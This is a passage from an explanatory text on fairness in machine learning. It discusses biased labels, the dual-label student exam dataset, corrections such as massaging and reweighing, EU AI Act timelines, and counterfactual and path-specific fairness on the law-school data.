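| COMPAS | 0.205 | 0.016 | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Communities and crime | 0.421 | 0.011 | 11.6% | 30.1% |
| German credit | 0.077 | 0.014 | 24.9% | 25.2% |
| Adult | 0.117 | 0.004 | 14.2% | 16.5% |

The error figures are hard to interpret because they measure how often predictions differ from the recorded labels. If those labels are biased in the way Jiang and Nachum assume, a correct model's predictions should differ from them. If the labels are accurate, the jump from 11.6% to 30.1% in the data on communities and crime is a serious loss of accuracy. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, so it shows that the method enforces a fairness criterion but doesn't show that it recovers the truth.

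One further test did have true labels. Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". A model trained on the true labels was 97.85% accurate. Ordinary training on the altered labels gave 88.18%, the standard constraint method 94.05% and reweighting 96.16%. Reweighting recovered most of the lost accuracy, but Jiang and Nachum had given the algorithm the digit's true frequency by setting it to predict "2" for 10% of images. An employer using this method would need to know what share of women are qualified before correcting the labels.

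## Exam predictions by biased annotators: testing methods against fairer labels

Jiang and Nachum's results on public datasets were hard to interpret because they could only measure errors against the recorded labels, which counts every corrected label as a mistake. Most tests of fairness methods have this problem. For example, at half its size, the firm with unfair managers from the first section would have 500 applicants of each sex and would hire all 250 qualified men but only 150 of the 250 qualified women. A model that accepted exactly the 500 qualified people would disagree with the records about 100 women and score 90% for accuracy, while a model that copied the managers would score 100%.

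Simulated data can provide both biased and fair labels, but researchers who design both the bias and the correction can easily make the two fit each other. Lenders (2024) adds in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* that simulations often flip labels at random within a group, whereas real discrimination also depends on a person's other characteristics. A better test needs a dual-label dataset, which contains both a biased label and a fairer one for each real person.

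### 856 students with two labels each

Daphne Lenders and Toon Calders built a dataset with both biased and fairer labels, which they presented in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023). They started with existing data on 856 high-school students, half of them girls, including details such as study time and alcohol consumption and each student's exam grade out of 20, where 10 is a pass. They used the exam result as the fair label. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), Lenders and Calders point out that every student had the chance to sit the exam, whereas rejected job applicants never get to show how they would have performed. Teachers also typically mark exams against set criteria, and the pass rates were close, at 84% for girls and 81% for boys.

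The biased labels came from volunteers recruited through social media and survey-exchange websites. Each volunteer ranked eight students and guessed their grades from profiles that gave eight characteristics and a typical male or female name. Lenders and Calders expected the guesses to favour girls, because of the stereotype that boys are lazier and less mature at school. In a pilot study, they had shown people the same profiles with the sexes swapped, and some profiles got lower grades when the student was a boy.

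The main study also primed some of the volunteers. One group saw three example students, two boys with grades of 5 and 10, and a girl with 17. Another saw a graph suggesting that risk factors harm boys more than girls. For instance, more than six absences supposedly made boys about 15% more likely to fail, but girls only about 4%. A third group saw nothing extra.

Lenders and Calders then changed the label of the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight to "fail" and the two highest-ranked to "pass". The other four kept their exam results, so half of the "biased" labels are real results.

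| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 361 | 346 |
| Labelled as passing | 324 | 248 |
| Passed, but labelled as failing | 54 | 105 |
| Failed, but labelled as passing | 17 | 7 |

Of the students who had passed, 30% of the boys and 15% of the girls received a failing label. The gap in pass rates grew from 3.5 percentage points to 17.8. A model that predicted every exam result correctly would agree with only 79% of the biased labels.

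The volunteers' errors also followed a stereotype of the bad student. Lenders lists the subgroups with the most students wrongly predicted to fail, and readers can work out from her counts how strongly study time affected these errors.

| Share who passed but were labelled as failing | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Studied less than two hours a week | 32% | 36% |
| Studied more | 8% | 16% |

Among students who studied little, the volunteers treated girls almost as harshly as boys. But 184 boys studied little and only 88 girls did, so a prejudice about study habits harmed boys more overall. These errors violate Blum and Stangl's assumption that mislabelling is random within each demographic group.

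### Massaging and reweighing

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes two of the oldest corrections for biased training data. Both give the two groups the same rate of positive labels and then train an ordinary model on the adjusted data.

Massaging changes the labels of applicants near the decision boundary until women and men are labeled "hired" at the same rate. To find these applicants, a developer trains a ranker that scores each person's chance of a positive label. The developer then changes the highest-scoring rejected women to "hired" and an equal number of the lowest-scoring hired men to "rejected". At the firm with 1,000 applicants, this means changing the labels of 50 women and 50 men, which leaves 200 hired people of each sex.

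Reweighing leaves the labels alone and makes some records count for more than others. Each combination of group and label gets the weight

expected count / observed count,

where the expected count is the number there would be if sex and hiring were unrelated. The firm hired 400 of its 1,000 applicants, or 40%, so one would expect 200 of the 500 women to have got jobs.

| | Observed | Expected | Weight |
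|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 150 | 200 | 1.33 |
| Hired men | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Rejected women | 350 | 300 | 0.86 |
| Rejected men | 250 | 300 | 1.20 |

Both methods move each group to the overall rate of 40%, although half the applicants of each sex were qualified. Blum and Stangl's version of reweighting instead raises the women's rate to the men's.

A wrong overall rate doesn't always lead to wrong decisions. In the earlier example with school results, 80% of strong applicants and 20% of weak ones are qualified. The managers hired 120 of the 250 strong women, or 48%, and because this is less than half, an ordinary model rejects all strong women. Reweighing counts the 120 hired women as 160 and the 130 rejected women as about 111, which raises the positive share to 59%, so the model accepts strong women. It still accepts strong men and rejects weak applicants of both sexes, so it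 now follows the best rule available.

Massaging leads to the same rule, but it makes the labels less accurate. The 50 men it marks as rejected are weak on paper but were all qualified. The 50 women it marks as hired come from the 130 strong women whom the managers turned down, and about 19 of the 50 weren't qualified. The number of wrong labels rises from 100 to about 138. The model still makes the right decisions because it only needs most strong applicants to be labeled as hired and most weak applicants as rejected.

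Kamiran and Calders presented fairness and accuracy as a trade-off, in which a model can be more accurate if its developer allows more discrimination. They measured accuracy on unmodified test data. But one of their own examples is an employment bureau whose records systematically favour white men for senior posts, and high accuracy on those records would suggest that the model had learned the same bias.

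### Scores against the guesses and against the exam

Lenders and Calders trained models on the biased labels and tested them on students left out of the training data, once against the biased labels and once against the exam results. They tried massaging and three other methods. Situation testing compares each person with similar people in both groups. If outcomes differ greatly between the two groups, it treats the difference as a sign of discrimination and removes it from the labels. The other two, meta-fair learning and exponentiated gradient reduction, build demographic parity into training.

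Massaging and exponentiated gradient reduction looked effective when judged on the biased labels, because they narrowed the gap between boys and girls with little loss of accuracy. When judged against the exam results, they still narrowed the gap but were less accurate than a model with no correction. Lenders calls this "window dressing", because more boys were predicted to pass, but often not the ones who deserved to. Situation testing gave more promising results, especially with logistic regression. Meta-fair learning had acceptable accuracy but left a relatively large gap.

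Massaging may have done badly because its ranker learns from the volunteers' labels and so gives low scores to boys who study little. Massaging changes the label to a pass for the highest-scoring boys among those labelled as failing, so it tends to skip the boys the volunteers misjudged most often.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested ten methods on the same students, running each at several strengths. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate on the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off on the biased labels ranked lower on the exam results.

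The two studies disagree about exponentiated gradient reduction, which both tested. Lenders and Calders found that it reduced accuracy on the exam results, while Defrance and colleagues report that accuracy generally improved as models became fairer. The studies used different models and settings, and Lenders and Calders also found that the choice of model could change how well a method worked. The dataset has only 856 students, so an accuracy near 78% has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way, although comparing methods on the same students reduces the uncertainty. It would be unwise to pick a method from these results. Both teams did find that biased test labels can favour the wrong method, so that conclusion is better supported.

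*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) reports the same problem in active learning, a way of choosing which cases to label next. One popular strategy, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases the model is least sure about. Of five strategies, it produced the smallest gap in accuracy between men and women when measured against the observed labels, but the largest when measured against what those labels were supposed to represent. Tests on detecting offensive language showed a similar pattern.

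### Adding known bias to real data

Collecting guesses from volunteers is slow and gives researchers little control over the kind of bias they get. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, instead took real data with little difference between men and women, treated it as the truth, and added known biases to it. They trained models on the biased data and tested them on the original. They used the school exam data from Lenders and Calders's study and records from two Open University courses with more than 7,000 students each. Boys and men were the disadvantaged group throughout.

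To create label bias, they changed each student's score S before deciding who had passed:

biased score = S − β × A × scale + noise

A is 1 for boys and 0 for girls, β sets the strength of the bias, and the scale is half the range of the scores. If grades run from 0 to 20, the scale is 10, and a β of 0.2 lowers every boy's grade by two marks. Without the noise, a boy who earned 11 gets 9 and fails.

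They also removed people from the data in three ways:

- Random selection removes boys regardless of their scores.
- Self-selection removes mostly boys with low scores. In hiring, a similar pattern arises when less qualified women don't apply for jobs in male-dominated fields, but similarly qualified men do.
- Malicious selection removes boys who passed and girls who failed, which makes boys look worse than they are.

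Random selection did little harm, so Legast and colleagues left it out when they compared eight corrections. The table gives their main findings for five of these corrections.

| Correction | Label bias | Self-selection | Malicious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helps, but can do harm if the bias is strong | Works well | Works well |
| Massaging | Narrows gaps, with little gain in accuracy | Adds unfairness | Overcorrects |
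| Switching uncertain predictions to equalise pass rates | Best method for moderate or strong bias | Adds unfairness and lowers accuracy | Overcorrects |
| Removing sex from the data | Usually helps | Works well | Works well |
| Adjusting predictions towards equalized odds | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |

Reweighing suits selection bias because it gives more weight to the kinds of people who are missing. If missing people are the only fault in the data, massaging replaces correct labels with wrong ones. This does more harm under self-selection, where many of the weaker boys are missing and the remaining boys pass more often than girls. Massaging can only change boys' labels to "pass" and girls' to "fail", so it widens the gap. Switching uncertain predictions has the same fault because it also changes boys' results only to "pass" and girls' only to "fail".

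Removing sex worked well partly because sex had almost no connection with passing in the original data. Legast and colleagues expect it to work less well where other features reveal the sensitive attribute. Removing sex also reduced accuracy when label bias affected most of the dataset, as in the science and technology course, where 82% of the students were men.

In that course, with label bias added, the methods that came closest to the true results scored poorly on a biased test set. Massaging and removing sex from the data scored well on that test set but were much less accurate on the true results. Label bias distorted accuracy and equalized odds but not demographic parity, which depends only on predictions. Selection bias distorted every measure tested. A developer with only biased test data therefore can't solve the problem by choosing a different fairness measure.

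### Wrong labels and missing people

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compares these two faults by adding each to standard datasets. The table gives the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points. Relabelling here means changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | No added bias | 80% of group missing | 20% of positives relabelled | 80% of positives relabelled |
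|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 52 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 9 | 40 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 21 |
| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

In Adult, relabelling a fifth of the positives did far more harm than removing four fifths of the women. COMPAS and Folktables seem to have changed so little because their other features are weak proxies for the sensitive attribute. The researchers tested this by training a second model to guess the attribute from those features, with 0.5 being chance and 1 a perfect score. It scored 0.998 for the X-rays and 0.93 for sex in Adult, but only about 0.69 for race in COMPAS and 0.68 in Folktables. When a model can't infer who belongs to the disadvantaged group, the bad labels affect its predictions for everyone. The advantaged group's true positive rate also fell in COMPAS and Folktables,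 so the small gap between groups there partly reflects worse results for both.

This experiment removed people at random, which is the mildest form of selection bias. Legast and colleagues agree that random removal does little harm when the groups are otherwise alike. But in their tests, self-selection and malicious selection caused substantial unfairness when the features were poor predictors of the result. Missing data can therefore matter a good deal if the reason people are missing relates to their group and how well they would have done.

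The finding that training without the disadvantaged group can be better than using mildly biased labels also needs some caution. With 20% of positives relabelled, leaving the group out gave a smaller average gap in six of eight comparisons. In five of those six, the difference was smaller than its standard deviation across repeated runs. The exception was unmarried people in the Adult dataset, for whom the gap fell by 13 percentage points.

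### Does fairness have to cost accuracy?

There is now fairly strong evidence that improving fairness need not reduce accuracy, though many researchers have treated this trade-off as unavoidable. In simulations by Wick and colleagues, fairness methods made models more accurate on unbiased data, a result that Favier and colleagues later set out to explain. Defrance and colleagues found the same improvement with real students and human prejudice. Legast and colleagues found it with several of their corrections and kinds of bias, and also found that demographic parity and equalized odds improved together when measured on the original data.

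The trade-off between fairness and accuracy can come from how accuracy is measured. At the firm with 1,000 applicants, closing the gap between men and women appears to lower accuracy by ten points when measured against the records, but raises it by ten points when measured against who was really qualified.

But fairness and accuracy do conflict at the firm with fair managers, where fewer women are qualified and Yeom and Tschantz's limit on accuracy under demographic parity applies. Legast and colleagues chose data in which men and women passed at almost the same rate, so a perfectly accurate model would nearly satisfy demographic parity. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on such a fair world. Their results refute the claim that fairness always reduces accuracy, but a bank or an employer can't use them to predict whether it will in a particular case.

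### How far to trust the fairer labels

Few datasets have both biased and fairer labels. Defrance and colleagues used only one, and their other tests relied on American census data with a single set of labels. In those tests, accuracy fell as they set stricter limits on unfairness, but without fairer labels to compare against, nobody can say how much of that loss reflects worse predictions.

Some students had private tutors or more help at home, and their exam results accurately reflect those advantages. Lenders warns researchers not to use the dataset to test whether a method makes up for such inequalities. They can use it to test whether a method undoes the volunteers' prejudice, but any historical bias in the exam results counts as correct.

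The volunteers are also an imperfect substitute for real decision-makers. They knew eight facts about each student and had nothing at stake, and many had just seen material designed to trigger a stereotype. An experienced manager knows more about applicants and may discriminate for different reasons. Still, the volunteers' prejudice was more complicated than anything in the formulas, because it depended on study habits and sometimes favoured girls who had failed.

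A fairness method can look better than it is when a formula creates the bias it is tested on. When Legast and colleagues subtracted the same number of marks from every boy's score, the boys who wrongly failed were those who had only just passed. Massaging assumes that wrong labels lie near the boundary between passing and failing, which is close to the bias this formula creates. It narrowed the gaps in these tests with little loss of accuracy, but it made predictions less accurate on the volunteers' labels. Users of ProbLog4Fairness would face the same difficulty because they have to describe how the bias arose.

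### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including many used in employment and education, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. Training data must also be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticises the rules for not defining how developers should do this. These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for systems built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). One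 reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amendments also extend the legal basis under EU data protection law for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers often need to process such data because they can't compare outcomes by ethnicity, for example, without knowing people's ethnicity.

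## Law-school admissions and counterfactual fairness

Lenders and Calders treated exam results as the fair label, although some students had private tutors or more help at home. Removing the effect of such advantages requires an estimate of how a student would have done without them, which a causal model can provide. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues based a fairness criterion on such estimates and tested it on data about American law students.

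Kusner and colleagues used a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 law schools. It gives each student's race, sex, score on the LSAT (the entrance exam), grade-point average (GPA) before law school, and average grade in the first year. A law school might want to predict an applicant's first-year grade from the other information. The researchers believe that race and sex influence the LSAT score, the GPA and the first-year grade, so their causal graph has arrows from race and sex to all three.

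### What counterfactual fairness requires

A prediction is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. X stands for the person's recorded features and U for background variables that nothing else in the graph affects. The conditions after the bar describe the actual person and are the same on both sides. The subscript A←a′ means changing the person's group and letting the effects run through the graph, so a different race may also bring a different LSAT score.

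Suppose that score = 150 + 5K − 4A, where K is a hidden variable for knowledge and A is 1 for the disadvantaged group. An applicant with A = 1 scored 151. Computing the applicant's counterfactual score, with A = 0, takes three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the hidden variable from the record. Since 151 = 150 + 5K − 4, K is 1.
2. Action: change A to 0 and leave K alone.
3. Prediction: recalculate the score, which is now 150 + 5 = 155.

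A model that ranks applicants by score would have ranked this person higher if A were 0, so it is counterfactually unfair even if A is not an input. A model that ranks applicants by K would rank this person the same with either value of A. It would also rank this person above someone with A = 0 who actually scored 151, because that applicant's K is only 0.2.

Real scores also depend on chance. If the formula had a random error with a standard deviation of 5, and K had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of K from a score of 151 would be 0.5, give or take about 0.7. Other evidence, such as the GPA, would make this estimate more precise.

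Leaving race out of a model can make it less fair. In an insurance example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's preference for red cars equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to that race. Two drivers with an aggression of 3, one of that race and one not, then have preference scores of 5 and 3. A model that includes race can learn to subtract the 2 and set the same premium for both, while a model that uses only car preference charges the first driver more.

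A weaker criterion would require only that changing everyone's race leave the average prediction unchanged. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a model could satisfy it while treating half the people much worse and the other half much better.

### Three ways to build a fair predictor

A prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that race and sex do not affect. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find such variables, each requiring stronger assumptions than the last.

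- Level 1 uses only recorded variables that race and sex don't affect. The law-school data has none.
- Level 2 adds a latent variable. Kusner and colleagues assume that a student's knowledge, K, influences GPA, LSAT score and first-year grade, along with race, sex and chance. K has the same bell-shaped distribution in every group. They infer each student's likely K from the data and predict grades from that. The fair causal autoencoder, a later method, infers hidden variables with neural networks.
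- Level 3 assumes that each score is the sum of an effect of race, an effect of sex and an individual remainder. A regression estimates the effects of race and sex, and the model uses the remainders for GPA and LSAT to predict grades.

At Level 3, the applicant who scored 151 is 5 points above the A = 1 average of 146, just as an applicant who scored 155 is 5 points above the A = 0 average of 150. In effect, the method compares each applicant with others in their own group.

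| Model | Inputs | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Remainders of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades. In the Level 2 model, first-year grades have a random component with a standard deviation of 1, so even the full model predicts them poorly. The fair models' errors are 5 to 6% larger than the full model's.

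Kusner and colleagues tested fairness by using the fitted Level 2 model to generate students, first with their actual race and sex and then with altered ones. The full and unaware models' predictions changed when race changed, but barely when sex changed, because sex had little effect on GPA or LSAT scores. The test shows that these ordinary models would be unfair if the Level 2 model were correct, but it doesn't establish that the Level 2 model accurately describes American law schools.

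### When first-year grades are biased too

The models learn from first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues think are biased. The fair models' larger errors are therefore hard to interpret, as are Jiang and Nachum's results.

The method can still correct some of this bias. Suppose that grade = 60 + 5K − 4A and that a quarter of students have A = 1. Since K is unrelated to A, a model trained only on K learns the average relationship, grade = 59 + 5K. It predicts 64 for every student with K = 1, although their actual grades are 65 if A = 0 and 61 if A = 1. The predictions are slightly wrong for both groups, but they rank students correctly by K.

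The correction is the same whether professors marked one group down or those students really learned less because they had to work long hours. Kusner and colleagues accept this in their loan example, where the default records are correct but some people defaulted because prejudiced employers wouldn't hire them. They would still remove the effect of race from the prediction. Counterfactual fairness therefore corrects for label bias and historical bias together, which is convenient for anyone who wants to remove both but a problem if one needs to know who will actually repay.

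Giving K the same distribution in every group is a version of "we're all equal", so it assumes an answer to the question we couldn't answer from the hiring records. It also makes "knowledge" a misleading name for K, because if one group went to worse schools, its members may well know less on average. K is closer to what they would have known with the same schooling.

The method does not correct every bias. If professors marked down only the most able students with A = 1, the model would underestimate, for all students, how much knowledge raises scores. Selection bias is also a problem, because the survey covers only people whom law schools admitted. Suppose schools had demanded more of applicants with A = 1, so that those admitted had a K 0.4 higher on average. This would add 2 points to their average score and hide half of the 4-point penalty. A model that assumes equal knowledge would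 then give applicants with A = 1 credit for only 2 of the points they lost. Silva (2024), one of the criterion's inventors, agrees in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that selection bias is extremely important.

The formula also assumes that everyone with A = 1 lost the same four points. Silva discusses an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who imagine a law-school applicant with a disability that halves the hours she can study. Her grades are good enough to apply, so she is probably exceptional, but they argue that a counterfactually fair model would treat her as an average applicant without the disability. Silva replies that the model would rank her at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same grades, since her grades would have been no lower without the disability. That answers only part of the objection, because a model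 that adds the same amount for every disabled applicant still gives her no more credit than someone whose disability hardly affected their grades.

### Blocking only the unfair routes

In its basic form, counterfactual fairness removes every effect of race or sex on the prediction, which can be too strict. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male ones. Women had applied to more competitive departments. After researchers adjusted for this, women had a slightly higher acceptance rate than men. If students are responsible for choosing competitive departments, the university did nothing wrong by admitting a smaller share of women overall.

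In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call department choice a resolving variable here, meaning that sex influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a causal path leads from sex to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. They prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of predictions, labels, features and group can generally detect this, because two different causal graphs can produce the same data.

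Path-specific fairness applies the same idea to counterfactuals by changing a person's race only along the unfair routes. In the LSAT example, suppose that 3 of the 4 lost points came from culturally biased questions and 1 from the choice of college courses, which the law school considers fair. The applicant's adjusted score is then 154 instead of 155.

Whether a route from sex to hiring is unfair depends on the job. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) gives the example of a construction firm. Sex affects applicants' results on a strength test, which the firm may reasonably use. Sex also affects hiring through the number of children an applicant has, and that route is unfair. For an accountant's job, the route through the strength test would be unfair too.

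Nabi and Shpitser choose the model that best fits the data while keeping the total effect along forbidden causal paths within set limits. They describe the result as the fair world closest to the real one. But new applicants come from the real world, so predictions for them must either leave out some of their information or average over the values they might have had in the fair world.

Nabi and Shpitser tried this on the COMPAS data from Broward County, predicting who would reoffend. They allowed race to act through prior convictions but forbade its direct effect. In an unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to Black multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. They required this figure to lie between 0.95 and 1.05.

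| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.8% |
| Direct effect of race constrained | 66.4% |
| Race left out | 64.0% |

The constraint reduced accuracy less than deleting race did. But this result depends on treating prior convictions as a fair route for race to affect the prediction, which Nabi and Shpitser assumed for illustration. Where police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, as with drugs, part of the effect through convictions is also discriminatory.

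### Splitting a gap into causal parts

The same reasoning can show where an existing gap comes from. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) divides a disparity into the attribute's direct effect, its indirect effect through intermediate variables, and a spurious part that the attribute doesn't cause.

A made-up university shows the arithmetic for the first two.

| | Apply to the competitive department | Admitted there | Admitted elsewhere | Admitted overall |
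|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 25% | 65% | 33% |
| Men | 30% | 20% | 60% | 48% |

The university admits 48% of men and 33% of women, a gap of 15 percentage points. If it treated women as it treats men, but women applied to the same departments as before, it would admit 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% of them. The gap is therefore the sum of a direct effect of being a man, 28 − 33 = −5 points, and an indirect effect through department choice, 48 − 28 = 20 points.

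The university could close the gap by raising women's admission rate by 15 points in each department. Demographic parity would then hold, but only because a direct effect of −20 points would cancel the indirect effect of 20 points. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a model to have no overall gap almost never ensures that each of the gap's causal components is also zero.

A hypothetical from Nabi and Shpitser, in which the sensitive attribute is a past conviction, illustrates the spurious part. An employer hires 6% of men with convictions and 20% of men without, and 1% of women with convictions and 5% of women without. Nearly everyone with a conviction is a man, and nearly everyone without one is a woman. As a result, the employer hires 5.95% of people with convictions and 5.15% of people without, so a conviction appears not to hurt applicants. If convictions were spread at random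 across equal numbers of men and women, the employer would hire 3.5% of people with convictions and 12.5% of people without. The causal effect of a conviction is therefore −9 percentage points, but it is hidden by a spurious 9.8 points due to the employer's preference for men.

If the graph is right and no unrecorded variable confounds the comparison, group-level effects like these are identifiable. Plečko and Bareinboim show that effects on a single individual generally are not, even with the whole graph, because nobody observes the same person in both groups. They criticise Kusner and colleagues' definition because it is unclear whether it refers to individual or group-level effects. Even at the group level, direct and indirect effects can't be separated using the data if an unrecorded trait, such as ambition, affects both which department people choose and whether they get in. Nabi and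 Shpitser suggest collecting better data or calculating bounds in such cases. They object to redrawing the graph just to get an answer, since the forbidden effect would still exist in the real world.

### Can one change a person's race and nothing else?

The calculation requires asking what an applicant would have scored if she had been white. Many scholars doubt that this question means anything. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland popularised the slogan "no causation without manipulation". On his view, a cause must be something that could have been different for the same person, such as a medical treatment, so race and sex don't count as causes.

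Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a different objection in 2020, arguing that sex is a social category partly made up of things like the departments women tend to choose. An arrow from sex to department choice implies that the two are separate. If they aren't, nobody can change one while holding the other fixed, and the split into direct and indirect effects loses its meaning.

In 2016, the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow replied to doubts like Holland's by describing race as a bundle of elements, such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can vary or compare some of these elements even if they can't vary race as a whole. The epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson had suggested an alternative in 2014, which was to ask how much of a racial gap would remain if, for example, childhood income had the same distribution in both groups. Answering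 that question doesn't require imagining a change of race.

Kusner and colleagues take a position close to Sen and Wasow's. They treat changing someone's race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if making them all at once is not. Silva more bluntly calls the objection a "zombie". Kilbertus and colleagues prefer to separate race from its proxies, such as a name or the language spoken at home, and remove only the proxies' influence. For example, if speaking another language at home lowers a verbal score by 6 points, the model can add 6 points for those applicants.

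*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers can often vary perceived race, for instance by changing the name on a job application. Such experiments are good evidence of how employers treat applicants. They are less help with the law-school model, because the 4-point penalty represents all the effects of race on a person's score over a lifetime, which changing a name on a form can't measure.

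The objection seems too strong if it means that race has no effects, since the name experiments find some. But it does show that "had she been white" has several meanings. If her family's income would have been different too, the penalty might be 4 points and her counterfactual score 155. If the income would have been the same, the penalty might be 2 points and the score 153. The law school has to choose one of these meanings before it can calculate her counterfactual score, and that choice is partly moral.

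*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* avoids the problem by holding race fixed and looking for other starting conditions that could have led to a different outcome.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applied such criteria to four predictors on the law-school data and found that different criteria can lead to different choices of model.

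### Missing variables and doubtful graphs

Someone who accepts race as a cause may still doubt the rest of the causal graph. For example, the survey model omits family wealth, which could raise both GPA and LSAT scores. The model may therefore attribute some of wealth's effect to GPA and miscalculate the scores a student would have had in another group.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measured how much such a hidden confounder could undermine counterfactual fairness. They first built a fair predictor on the assumption that the unexplained parts of GPA and LSAT are unrelated. Next they assumed a correlation p between the two parts, refitted the causal model and used it to calculate each student's counterfactual scores. Finally they gave those scores to the original predictor and measured the change in its predictions,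 which would be zero if the first model were right.

On the law-school data, unfairness jumped as soon as the correlation p rose above zero, climbed slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slight misfit in the model caused the first jump and that numerical problems caused the final rise. Negative correlations increased unfairness less. At every level of confounding they tried, the fair predictor was less unfair than either a model using all the variables or a model without race.

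That is encouraging, but the comparison favours the fair predictor. Kilbertus and colleagues defined the unfairness of the two ordinary models as the distance between those models' predictions and the fair predictor's, so the fair predictor is both one of the models compared and the standard for judging the others. Researchers also can't determine p from the data, so an expert has to judge how much confounding is plausible.

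*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses doubt about which arrows belong in the graph. It describes a measure called the positive switch rate, the share of people with a negative outcome who would get a positive prediction in the counterfactual world. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the criterion from single predictions to sets of plausible outcomes. It also describes a newer way to build a fair predictor, which averages a person's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighted by the size of each group. Suppose a model predicts a grade of 60 for the applicant with a score of 151 and 66 for her counterfactual self with a score of 155. If a quarter of applicants have A = 1, her fair prediction is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 66 = 64.5. A real applicant with A = 0 and a score of 155 gets the same prediction. This method can use all the features, but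 it needs the correct counterfactual scores.

### Is it demographic parity under another name?

In the law-school model, knowledge has the same distribution in every group. A predictor that uses only knowledge therefore gives every group the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) proves that any counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if its latent variables are independent of the sensitive attribute.

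They also argue that demographic parity leads to counterfactual fairness. Given any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, one can declare its output to be the latent variable. That variable is unrelated to race, so a prediction based on it alone is counterfactually fair. If this argument works, the causal model adds nothing beyond demographic parity.

Silva objects that labeling a number a latent variable doesn't make it a cause of anyone's test score. Suppose a college accepts the top half of women and the top half of men, which satisfies demographic parity. Whether this is fair to an admitted woman depends on whether she would also have been in the top half had she been a man. If discrimination lowered every woman's score by the same number of points, she would have been. If it lowered some women's scores much more than others', she may be in the top half mainly because she escaped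 it, and would have had only an average score as a man. Silva shows that the answer depends on the correlation between the score a person would have as a woman and the score the same person would have as a man. Nobody has both scores, so neither records nor experiments can reveal this correlation.

A university could satisfy demographic parity in admissions by filling its quota of women entirely with those who had faced few barriers (*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

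Silva is right about the logic, but the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that a predictor satisfying demographic parity may not be counterfactually fair if the causal model is fixed in advance. Their proof works because they choose the causal model after the predictor.

Their practical challenge is harder to dismiss. They reran the law-school experiment and added two simple formulas that adjust each group's predictions to match the distribution for the whole population, without a causal model. The formulas had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for Level 2. Level 3 did better, at 0.908, but its predictions still differed between groups, because subtracting each group's average doesn't make the rest of the distribution match. Silva attributes such failures to a wrong causal model, not to the definition of counterfactual fairness.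 He may be right, but an employer or a law school would be using a causal model of roughly this quality.

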